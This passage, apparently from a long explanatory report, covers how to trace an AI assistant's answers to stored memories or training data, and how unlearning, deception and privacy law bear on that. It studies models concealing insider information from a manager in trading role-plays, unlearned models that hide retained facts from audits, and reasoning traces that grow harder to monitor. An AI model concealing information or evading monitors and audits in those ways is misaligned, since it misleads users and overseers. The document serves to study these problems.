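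These errors make it harder to identify a memory, because the diagnosis and the recipe chat share a theme but differ in the details. If the context contained only the recipe chat, the tool might still describe a user with coeliac disease, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that the system had used the diagnosis. Comparing the description with the context would reveal this error, but that check wouldn't work if the context contained both memories.

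A good reconstruction also does not show which description is right, because several descriptions, some with invented details, can fit the same activations about equally well. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French reduced the reconstruction score only slightly. Deleting false claims generally lowered the score less than deleting true ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify the false claims in a single text.

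A simpler tool, the *Jacobian lens*, lists concepts represented in a model's middle layers without writing a full description. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some of the text positions it averages over add a lot of noise. Their improved version discards most of the poor readings and filters out spurious words. It finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, but a listed concept is still only a candidate cause.

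### Current use, and who has access

Anthropic's interpretability team no longer spends most of its effort on a full account of how a model works. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that such an account has proved difficult and that the team now favours work likely to improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

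Part of Anthropic's reason is that written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces are harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, a memory could shape more of an answer without appearing in the written reasoning.

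Lindsey considers translating a model's internal activity into text one of the more tractable approaches. Anthropic is beginning to base its monitoring of deployed models on such tools, although the team does not think they are reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Monitoring is easier than explaining memory use, because a monitor can flag a suspicious conversation for someone to investigate, and an invented detail may do little harm if the general theme is right. A user who asks which memory led the system to exclude ordinary restaurants, however, needs the detail to be correct.

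Few users could run any of these methods on their own assistant. AT2 needs attention weights, MIRAGE needs gradients, and the text tools need activations, which users can't get from the ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude apps. The companies can run such tests themselves, but a regulator without access to the model would have to rely on the company's report. For open models, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* announces free code and a public website where anyone can try the text tool.

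An outsider could feed a commercial assistant's context and answer into an open model and examine that model instead. Qi and colleagues suggest testing whether attributions stay accurate when a smaller model processes a larger one's answer. They also warn that forcing a model to process an answer it would not have written probably makes the attribution less valid. The outsider would also need the complete context, and the assistant's source panel may not list every memory in it.

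## Tracing an answer to what the model learned in training

Suppose a user asks a chatbot where a private person named Ellen Marsh lives. Memory and web search are off, and nothing else in the conversation mentions her. The model replies "27 Tanner Row, Wexcombe". Marsh and her address are invented, but assume the reply is correct. Unless the model made a lucky guess, the address came from its weights.

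No log can confirm this, because the model uses the same weights for every answer and there is no retrieval event to record. Deleting stored memories would not remove the address from the weights. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) describes what a model holds about people as learned associations between a person, a property and a value, in this case Marsh, home address and 27 Tanner Row. Someone has to find out which associations a model has learned before removing any of them.

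If Marsh asks where the model got her address, she may want to know which training text contains it, or which training text caused the model to say it. An engineer who has to remove the address may want to know where in the network the model stores it. These three questions need different methods, and answering one may not reliably answer the others.

### Memorised or guessed

Models sometimes repeat personal data from training. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) tested this with 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, giving models the text that came just before each one in the original document. Pythia-6.9b, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, completed 13.6 percent of them exactly, and the smallest Pythia model, with 160 million parameters, completed 2.7 percent. A user who asks about Marsh supplies much less of the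 original text, so these rates may not apply to ordinary questions.

A correct reply can also be a guess. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) tested whether models could reconstruct one personal detail from others. The models rarely could, and most of their successes relied on cues in the prompt. Roughly half involved common email domains such as Hotmail. A model could similarly guess Wexcombe if the user mentioned a local school, but it could hardly guess the street and house number. A tester could check by asking for the addresses of made-up people with similar names. If the model also puts them on Tanner Row, it is probably guessing.

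### Text that matches the answer

The most direct way to look for a source is to search the training data for the words of the answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built such a search for OLMo, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes all of their training data. For one of these models, that means 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The search has five steps:

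1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. A stretch can't continue past a full stop or a line break.
2. Keep the most distinctive stretches. The software multiplies together how common each token is and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer.
3. Fetch up to ten documents for each stretch, chosen at random if there are more.
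4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge extracts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. Here the query is the user's question plus the model's answer.

The search is fast because the software has already sorted every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so it can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. Tracing an answer of average length, 458 tokens, took about 4.5 seconds.

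For the Marsh reply, a page that reads "Ellen Marsh, 27 Tanner Row, Wexcombe" would prove that her address was next to her name in the training data, but not that the model learned it from that page. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the page affected the output or supports what the output says. A matching page might be about a bakery that used to be at number 27, for example. If thirty pages list the address, the user sees at most ten of them.

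Finding no match would prove less, because the search might find only fragments if the original page put the street and the town on separate lines. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after renaming the variables, which breaks a match at every new name. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below the paper's own method at ranking the true source first.

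The search also needs the full training data, which is often proprietary, so for most commercial chatbots only the company could run it. A public version would create a privacy risk, because anyone could use it to find the page that lists Marsh's address.

### Estimating influence

*Training data attribution* covers methods that estimate which training examples influenced an output. The obvious test would be to train the model again without the page and ask for the address, but nobody can afford to do this for each of several billion documents. An *influence function* estimates the result from the finished model:

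influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here z is a training example and q is the question together with the model's answer. L is the loss, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability. The gradient ∇L shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. H, the *Hessian*, describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse discounts weight changes that would sharply raise the average training loss. A positive score means removing z should make the answer less probable.

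Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradient for the Marsh answer is (2, 1). Page A has the gradient (2, 0) and page B has (0, 3). The curvature is 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second. The scores are then

- page A: (2 × 2) / 4 + (1 × 0) / 1 = 1
- page B: (2 × 0) / 4 + (1 × 3) / 1 = 3

so page B has more influence. If we ignored the curvature, page A would score 4 and page B would score 3, which reverses the order.

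For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian has 64 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three approaches. GradSim leaves out the curvature, K-FAC builds it from smaller matrices for each layer, and TrackStar estimates it from the gradients. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced TrackStar in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They compressed each gradient to 65,536 numbers, but the compressed gradients for 365 million training passages still took up 87 terabytes. They also scaled every gradient to the same magnitude, because long irrelevant passages otherwise tended to rank highest.

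The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with large models. For this reason, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) treats the score as the model's response to giving an example slightly more weight, not as a direct prediction of what would happen without it. The score therefore doesn't quite measure what Marsh wants to know, which is what the model would have said if it had never seen the page.

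### Checking the estimates by retraining

Researchers can check influence estimates by removing part of the training data, retraining the model and comparing the new loss with the predicted one. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, did this with Gemma-2B, a small Google model, leaving out a random 1 percent of the data each time from its *fine-tuning*, a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several other studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of changing the data.

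MAGIC does so well partly because it follows each example's influence through every step of training instead of estimating it from the finished model. Ilyas and Engstrom also fixed the starting weights and the order of the data, so only the removed examples differed between runs. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) point out in *f-INE* that without such controls, the same example can look critical in one training run and irrelevant in the next. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, got different results even when they repeated a stretch of training from the same starting point with the same data in the same order. They blame how training divides work among processors.

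If a model retrained without the page no longer gives Marsh's address, the missing page may not be the reason. To find out, a developer would have to train several models with the page and several without it, then compare how often each group gives the address. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) similarly define influence as a change in the distribution of outputs that different training runs would produce.

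Copies in the training data cause the same problem as interchangeable memories in a context. If three online directories list Marsh, removing one may change nothing, so the developer would have to remove all three together. MAGIC's accuracy also may not carry over to her case, because her page would probably be in the data for *pretraining*, the long first stage of training. Sindlinger and colleagues left MAGIC out of their comparison because it is hard to scale to many questions.

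### Influential text that does not state the fact

Chang and colleagues found that the training passages with the most influence on a model's answer often don't state the fact in question. They searched all the passages used to train an 8-billion-parameter model for 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located. BM25, which matches words, ranked a passage stating the fact in its top ten for 84.5 percent of the facts, compared with 51.5 percent for TrackStar, which estimates influence.

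The researchers then gave the finished model one extra training step on each of these passages. TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the correct answer more than 2.5 times as much as BM25's did. In one case, the model correctly gave Addis Ababa as the place where Alemayehu Shumye died, but the top-ranked passage was about a politics professor in California named Alemayehu Mariam. The model may have based its answer on the first name.

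The extra step is a substitute for retraining. It probably favours TrackStar, because a gradient predicts the effect of a small step better than the effect of leaving a passage out of training altogether. But experiments that did change the data also found that facts depend on more than the text that states them. Nadkarni and colleagues went back to early stages in the training of two OLMo models and replaced the documents that named both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, just before the model learned it. The models learned fewer of the facts, but they still scored 31 to 67 percentage points higher than they would have by always giving the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only when the researchers replaced every document that named either half, 17 to 44 percent of the data. Some of the remaining knowledge could have come from documents used earlier in training.

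*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports a similar result for Persian. After sentences that named both the subject and the object of a fact were removed, the model still got many of the facts right. The paper suggests that the model connected names that appeared in different sentences of the same document.

Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models on Wikipedia with and without the sentences behind certain facts. They examined only the facts that a model learned from the full data but not from the reduced data. Only 19 percent of the ten sentences ranked most influential for these facts named both halves of the fact, while 66 percent named one. This is partly because the method scales all gradients to the same length, which favours very short texts. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." made up 22 percent of the top sentences.

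Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found a more serious fault. They fine-tuned a model on made-up facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. When a single document taught a fact, an established method called TRAK usually ranked that document first. When 50 differently worded documents taught it, fewer than a tenth of them appeared in TRAK's top 50. Irrelevant documents that resembled the question made the results even worse.

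One cause is the loss function. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, then

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the log-odds loss,

where the log-odds loss is −log [p / (1 − p)]. Suppose the model has learned Marsh's address so well that it gives the next token of it a probability of 0.99. The usual gradient is then only a hundredth of the log-odds gradient, so the part of the page that states the address barely counts towards the page's score. Averaging over every word on the page dilutes it further.

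Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds loss and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test, a simple gradient method then found 100 percent of the teaching documents, up from 1 percent. They also tested both changes on a separate set of real facts by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining. With EK-FAC, a close relative of K-FAC, accuracy fell by 46 percent, compared with 30 percent before the changes, so the documents ranked highest after the changes mattered more.

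Poor scoring explains some of the gap Chang found between influential text and text that states the fact, but the retraining experiments show that part of the gap is real. Yu's main test used made-up facts, which the model could have learned only from the documents that stated them, whereas a model can work out or guess many facts about the real world.

A house number is more like one of Yu's made-up facts, because a model can't infer it from general patterns, so the model probably learned Marsh's address from text that states it. An influence method could still rank a page about another Marsh, or about Wexcombe, above the page with the address. Its scores would give a developer a shortlist of pages, but only retraining the model without those pages would show whether it needed them to learn the address.

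### Where the network holds a fact

An engineer might hope to find the address inside the model and change it there. The usual way to find it is *causal tracing*. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", for which the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researchers then copy the original activity back into a few neighbouring layers at one word and measure how much of the probability returns. A large recovery suggests that those layers carry the fact.

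Editing methods such as ROME change the weights of one layer so that the model gives a new answer, for example that the Space Needle is in another city. ROME's designers had used causal tracing to decide which layer to edit. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing results predicted where an edit would work, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13 at ROME's usual layer and close to zero at most others. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent. ROME's average success score was above 96 percent at every layer they tested except the last.

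GPT-J is an old model, but newer work has produced similar results. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, suggest how an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't hold the fact. They looked for a small set of weights in the edited layer that would undo many different edits when set to zero. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing 10 percent of the weights made the model prefer the original fact again after 82 percent of ROME edits that weren't used to choose the weights. In two newer models, the figures were 79 and 68 percent. If the edits had erased the original facts, zeroing weights chosen using other facts could not have restored them. Holmov and colleagues conclude that an edit adds a strong signal that draws the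 attention of later layers and drowns out the old fact.

In Marsh's case, causal tracing could show which layers carry her address for a particular wording of the question. It couldn't show which page the address came from or which weights to change to remove it. ROME could probably make the model output "14 Mill Lane" instead, and that edit would count as a success by the usual measure. But the old address might still be recoverable, and the new one might belong to somebody else.

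### Models that stop stating a fact

*Unlearning* methods train a model further so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. The standard for comparison is a model trained without that data, which researchers can build for small experiments. Most tests check only the unlearned model's outputs.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, looked inside 398 public models that had gone through unlearning by one of eight methods. The models had first learned facts about fictitious authors and then had training to forget some of them. The researchers asked questions that pointed to a forgotten author without giving the name, and kept the cases where the model didn't say the name either. They then used the Jacobian lens, the tool that lists concepts represented in a model's middle layers, to see whether the name was among the ten strongest candidates there.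 The score for each model is

(a − g) / (o − g),

where a is how often the name appeared in the unlearned model, o is how often it appeared in the original model, and g is how often it appeared in a model that never saw those authors. If the three rates are 62, 80 and 20 percent, the score is 42/60, or 0.7. A score of 0 matches the model that never learned the facts, and 1 means that unlearning made no difference inside the model.

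The median score was 0.69, and in 85 percent of the models the name appeared more often than in the model that never saw the authors. The score also helped predict which models would recover what they had lost when Song and colleagues fine-tuned them on questions about some of the forgotten authors, then asked about others. Models with higher scores needed fewer training steps, with a correlation of −0.70. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) likewise found that attacks succeeded more often on models with more remaining knowledge.

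Some unlearning does withstand fine-tuning. In one group of models, fine-tuning brought back almost none of the forgotten answers, but in another group, made with the same two methods and different settings, it brought back 70 to 80 percent. When a model was trained specifically to lower its audit score, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of answers that came back rose from 28 to 39 percent. The training had apparently hidden the information from the audit.

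*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) helps explain why information can survive unlearning. It compared a model's activity on the same text before and after unlearning and found very little difference in the first two-thirds of the layers. The model processed the sensitive information much as before, and its processing changed only near the output.

The closest work to the Marsh case is *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers details such as addresses and social insurance numbers. It found that supposedly forgotten details could still be recovered from the scores a model gives to each possible next token. A model that has been made to forget Marsh's address might answer that it doesn't know where she lives and still score "27" far above other house numbers. A tester would need to compare these scores with those from a model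 that wasn't trained on her address, because some house numbers are more common than others.

The tester could also fine-tune the model on other people's forgotten addresses and then ask for hers. If "27 Tanner Row" came back, the model must have kept it in some form, since the new training didn't include it. If it didn't come back, another attack might still recover it. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) cautions that failure to recover information directly doesn't show whether it is gone or intact. A good audit score for the whole model wouldn't show whether Marsh's address was gone either. When Song and colleagues used their measure to predict which individual facts would return, it ranked a returning fact above a lost one 50.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

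## When a misleading explanation is deceptive, and what it does to users

False and incomplete explanations can arise in several ways, most of which involve no attempt to mislead anyone, but the results can still look like lies. For example, a model may say it doesn't know where Ellen Marsh lives when it still holds her address after unlearning, or a source panel may leave out the diagnosis used to choose a list of restaurants.

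### Error, omission, rationalisation and deception

Suppose the assistant listed only gluten-free restaurants because of the saved diagnosis, but gives an old chat about recipes as the reason. The table shows four ways this could happen.

| | What happened | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Software attached the wrong record to the answer | The explanation disagrees with the retrieval log, and similar mistakes follow no pattern |
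| Omission | The panel had room for one memory, and the recipe chat ranked higher | The same rule drops harmless memories just as often |
| After-the-fact rationalisation | The model wrote a likely reason when the user asked | The model gives the same reason when a different memory caused the answer |
| Deception | The model or the company left out the diagnosis so that the user would not know it mattered | The diagnosis goes missing more often when its absence would mislead the user and bring some advantage |

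A deliberate omission can also be a deception, because "deception" refers to the reason something was left out. A rationalisation may mislead the user as badly as a deception does, but misleading the user is not why the system produces it.

### Looking for an intent to mislead

Yakov Shkolnikov, in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, defines deceit as output that misrepresents what the system knows and is intended both to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective. He imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the program trades and denies it. The transcript looks deceptive, but the denial came from a coin flip and wasn't intended to mislead anyone.

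Shkolnikov describes four mistakes researchers make when they infer deceit from a transcript, and tests for each with two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

*Deferred commitment* means treating a later report as proof that a choice or reason existed earlier. Shkolnikov told the models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, so the model's internal state was also identical and could not have held a different secret choice each time. When he later asked for the choice, the answers were spread across the ten options. When he wrote a secret choice into the context beforehand, the models gave that option about 99.9 percent of the probability. The models also justified whichever option had come up, but gave the real reason if the context already contained one.

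The restaurant list is different because something did cause it before the user asked. But even if the model's stated reason changes when the memory in its context changes, the model may just have read which memory was there.

*Selection misattribution* means assuming that the answer a model gave was the one it assigned the highest probability. Software usually picks words partly at random, so a model can give a less probable answer. Shkolnikov showed the models a log with seven warnings and asked whether it contained more than five. The software's settings left the false answer possible in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and in those cases about one reply in five was false. A single false "no" to "Did you use my diagnosis?" could therefore be due to chance, and a tester would have to ask many times or read the probabilities to tell.

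*Utility misattribution* means assuming that a model favours a falsehood because the falsehood misleads. To test this, Shkolnikov had the models play a trader who had received inside information and whose manager asked about it. Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when the manager did not know about the information than when the manager already knew, and Qwen's was 13 points higher, even though concealment brought no financial gain.

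This is the most direct evidence of the four that a model's answer can depend on what the recipient believes. But the effect varied greatly with wording, from 59 and 25 points when Shkolnikov phrased the question positively to 8 points and 1 point when he phrased it negatively. The version with the informed manager also repeats the information the model might conceal, and that repetition alone could make the true answer more likely. A follow-up on the wording was inconclusive.

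*Emergence misattribution* means crediting the model with a strategy that came from somewhere else. Telling the models how to conceal the tip, as well as giving them a reason to, raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. The reason alone had much less effect. Even without such instructions, a model may have learned the strategy from its training data. Shkolnikov concludes that none of his experiments shows a model with a deceptive objective of its own.

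### What an incomplete explanation proves about intent

A reasoning trace that never mentions the diagnosis is what a deceptive model might write, but many models leave personal information out of their traces anyway. An omission is evidence of deception only if it is more likely with deception than without it:

odds of deception after the omission = odds before × P(omission | deception) / P(omission | no deception).

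Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 1 percent chance that an assistant hides health memories on purpose. A deceptive assistant would always leave out the diagnosis, and an ordinary one would leave it out 60 percent of the time. After seeing one omission, the auditor should raise the estimate to about 1.7 percent. An unfaithful trace or an incomplete panel is therefore only very weak evidence of intent.

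A pattern of omissions can be much stronger evidence. If a panel regularly leaves out health memories but keeps equally influential memories about sport, limited space is a poor explanation. Someone may have set a filter, but perhaps to protect users from people looking over their shoulder. OpenAI removes the sources from shared conversations, and the obvious purpose is privacy. An investigator would need the company's design documents or test results to find out what the filter was for.

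If the trace shows the model planning to name the recipe chat so that the user won't object, that would also be stronger evidence of deception than silence, because an ordinary omission would rarely produce such a passage. The investigator would still have to check whether the plan came from the company's instructions.

### The model and the company

Either the model or the company that runs it can mislead the user on its own. The model writes the trace and any explanation the user asks for. The company decides what the panel shows, what its labels say, and whether users see the full trace. If the trace names the diagnosis but the company's summary omits it, the summary is misleading even though the model's trace is accurate.

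A company may in good faith display everything the model writes, but the model may still name the wrong memory. If the company knows from its own tests that this happens often and still advertises the explanations as accurate, it may be deceiving users even though the model has no intent.

Instructions from the company make responsibility harder to assign. Shkolnikov compares a model following a deceptive prompt to a person reading from a misleading script, where the strategy comes from whoever wrote the script. If a company told its assistant never to admit using health information, the resulting denials would be good evidence about the company but not about the model. Testers could remove the instruction and see whether the denials stop, but no experiment on the model can replace evidence from people and documents about what the company intended.

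### Deceptive practices without proof of intent

US consumer protection law uses "deceptive" in a wider sense. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. Under the 1983 *FTC Policy Statement on Deception*, the agency will find deception if three conditions hold:

- A representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers.
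- The consumers it would mislead are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- It is *material*, which means that it is likely to affect what they choose or do about the product.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to mislead anyone, or that anyone was misled. But if the company meant customers to understand a claim in a certain way, the FTC presumes that this reading is reasonable and that the claim matters to them.

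A source panel could meet these conditions even if the company didn't intend to deceive anyone. Suppose the panel lists memories that the assistant "used", and the company means only that the system retrieved them. Many users would reasonably think those memories shaped the answer. Under the FTC's policy, a seller whose claim has two reasonable meanings is liable if one of them is false.

Leaving out the diagnosis is harder to judge. The FTC does not treat every omission as deceptive, even when the missing information would help consumers. It asks whether consumers need the information to avoid being misled by what the company did say or do. A panel headed "All memories used" would therefore be much riskier than one headed "Some memories that may have contributed". A warning on a help page might not correct the heading, because the FTC judges the overall impression and says fine print may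 not correct a misleading claim.

Materiality would probably be easier to show, because the FTC generally considers claims and omissions material if they significantly involve health. A user might also delete the recipe chat, believing this would stop the assistant from drawing on a medical condition. The FTC can ask for evidence, such as a consumer survey, on whether users take a panel for a complete list.

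The FTC has already applied Section 5 to AI. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, cites cases against DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv Technologies and Workado over claims about AI performance. In July 2026, the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI systems that steer their output away from accuracy. Mondaq's *FTC Takes Aim At AI Accuracy* quotes the FTC's position that a company's motives for deceiving consumers are "irrelevant" under Section 5.

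Not every wrong explanation is a violation. Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment On AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains that the proposal excludes ordinary errors caused by technical limits and targets deliberate decisions to put another objective ahead of accuracy without telling users. A company that deliberately hid health memories could still have a problem, even if its motive was kind. It would have to disclose the choice prominently, and a line in the terms of service would not be enough.

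The proposal covers answers in general and creates no new legal duties. The digital rights group EFF (2026) wants the FTC to withdraw it, arguing that it violates the First Amendment, exceeds the agency's authority and is too vague. The FTC closed the consultation on 31 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The 1983 test does not depend on what happens to the proposal.

### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

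Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested whether people trust wrong answers that come with persuasive explanations. Each of 205 participants saw 40 questions on subjects such as medicine, business, law and mathematics, along with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten of the answers were correct and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based the rating on.

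They named the explanation about 65 percent of the time, whether the answer was right or wrong. The table shows the average ratings for the two most common reasons.

| Main reason for the rating | Trust in correct answers | Trust in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| The participant's own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |

Fan and colleagues' conclusion that users trust both kinds of explanation almost equally holds for the ratings that participants based on the explanation, but not for the study as a whole. Across all ratings, correct answers scored about 0.37 points higher than wrong ones. The gap was about 1.3 points on easy questions, but on the hardest questions participants trusted wrong answers slightly more than correct ones.

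The study also had no condition without explanations, so it can't show how much trust the explanations added, if any. The researchers had removed the least convincing explanations beforehand, and they measured stated trust, not what people did with the answers.

The difference between the two rows of the table matters for memory. Users can often tell that a stored memory is false because they know their own lives, but they know almost nothing about which memories the assistant retrieved or relied on. Someone who reads "because you asked for gluten-free recipes" can confirm that the chat took place, but has to rely on the explanation to judge whether that chat produced the list.

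### When explanations help people judge

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) divided 125 people who had finished high school into five groups of 25, one of which saw only answers. Each person received eight very hard science and mathematics problems with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned a bonus for judging correctly.

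| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference | Found the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | – |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 72.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 64.0% |
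| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 56.5% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full trace accepted many more correct answers and no more wrong ones. They told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw two-sided explanations. These results don't support Palod and colleagues' description of traces and one-sided arguments as persuasive but not informative, or their claim that only two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

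The group that saw two-sided explanations accepted wrong answers least often, at a rate about 7 percentage points below that of the group that saw no explanation. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the margin of error on that difference is at least 14 points. Two-sided explanations deserve a larger trial. In a memory panel, they might show evidence that a memory did not affect the answer as well as evidence that it did.

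The ratings in the last column are the most worrying result for anyone who wants faithful explanations. Participants rated how well each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They gave the highest ratings to the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterward, and the lowest to the real traces. A company that chose its explanations by user ratings could easily end up with the less faithful kind.

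Other studies also found benefits. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about whom or what to trust, with and without a model's explanations. The explanations improved their accuracy by 29 percent and their confidence by 25 percent, so the added confidence was at least partly justified. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources they could check made them rely less on incorrect ones.

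But sources don't always help. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they barely supported the answer. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of answers based on retrieved documents, people did not always put more trust in the better of two answers.

Explanations seem to help most when they give people something to check. But in all of these experiments, people judged whether an answer deserved trust, not what had caused it. A user could correctly decide that the restaurants on a list are all gluten-free and still be wrong about which memory put them there. To measure that kind of error, researchers would have to show people complete and incomplete panels, ask them which memories had shaped the answer, and compare their replies with the results of removal tests.

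### What users want to know about a memory

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China about AI assistants with memory, using ChatGPT as the main example. One complained that ChatGPT shows when it updates a memory but "won't tell you which memory was used", and wondered whether it used all of them every time. Another thought the system needed to show how memory affects its answers to be less of a black box.

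Several participants wanted more than a list of sources. One said the model should have to know why it used a memory. Others wanted to see what the assistant had inferred about them and how confident it was, and to be able to delete the inference. Zhang and colleagues suggest footnotes or pop-up notes that give the reason for using a memory, along with a record of where each memory came from.

The participants were 19 to 27 years old and mostly well-educated students, so their wishes may not be typical. Many misunderstood how memory works. Some believed it lasted only for one conversation, and others believed their chats went straight into the model's training. These two groups could understand the note "from your memory" quite differently.

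*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) reports similar requests from 12 disabled adults in the United States. One had set up a nutrition persona in Gemini. When they asked in an ordinary chat where to have dinner with a friend, Gemini told them that a suggestion didn't fit their diet. Another wanted the assistant to say which earlier remark it was using and why it was mentioning that remark now. Five participants discussed a visible record of what the assistant stores and where the information in an answer comes from, and all five liked the idea.

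*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) proposes that a companion app link to the memories it retrieved, which would meet part of this demand. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) calls for a reason as well, in the form "We are recommending this because you previously...". A model can complete that sentence convincingly for almost any memory in its context, so users who ask for reasons could get more explanations without learning more about what shaped the answer.

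Some users also don't want to supervise their assistant. Of the eight people who discussed a control for choosing whether the assistant remembers each message, four rejected it. One said they would never use it, because they don't notice when the assistant saves something and wouldn't notice when it doesn't. Another told Taheri and colleagues, "Sometimes I don't mind, the less I know, the better." This participant wanted to be able to make the assistant forget health symptoms but thought that controls over what it shares between conversations would be overwhelming.

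## What privacy law asks an explanation to show

Users who want to know what an assistant did with their information also have legal rights. In the European Union, most of these come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers *personal data*, any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The main duties fall on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. For a memory feature, this is usually the company that runs the assistant.

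Most of these rights depend on what data the company holds and what its software does with it, rather than on whether a memory changed a particular answer. That helps users, because it is much easier to prove that a memory was stored or retrieved than that it influenced an answer.

### Retrieval counts as processing

Article 4(2) of the GDPR defines processing as any operation performed on personal data, including storage, retrieval, consultation and use. A company that retrieves a memory has therefore processed it, even if the memory does not affect the model's answer. If the chat about gluten-free recipes reached the model's context, but only the saved diagnosis of coeliac disease affected which restaurants went on the list, the company still processed both.

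Even if the search did not retrieve the diagnosis, the company was still storing it, and storage counts as processing. The search probably also checked it, since a similarity search compares the question with the stored records. "We did not use your diagnosis" could therefore be true of the answer but still misleading about the processing.

The table shows what someone has to establish under each rule, and whether it matters that the diagnosis changed the list.

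| GDPR rule | What has to be established | Does influence on the list matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | What the company holds about the user | No |
| Rectification (Article 16) | Whether the diagnosis is wrong | No |
| Erasure (Article 17) | Whether the user has grounds for erasure, and where the copies are | No |
| Purpose limitation (Article 5(1)(b)) | Why the company collected the diagnosis, and what it did with it later | Not necessarily, since retrieval can be enough |
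| Special categories of data (Article 9) | Whether the information concerns health, and whether an exception such as explicit consent applies | No |
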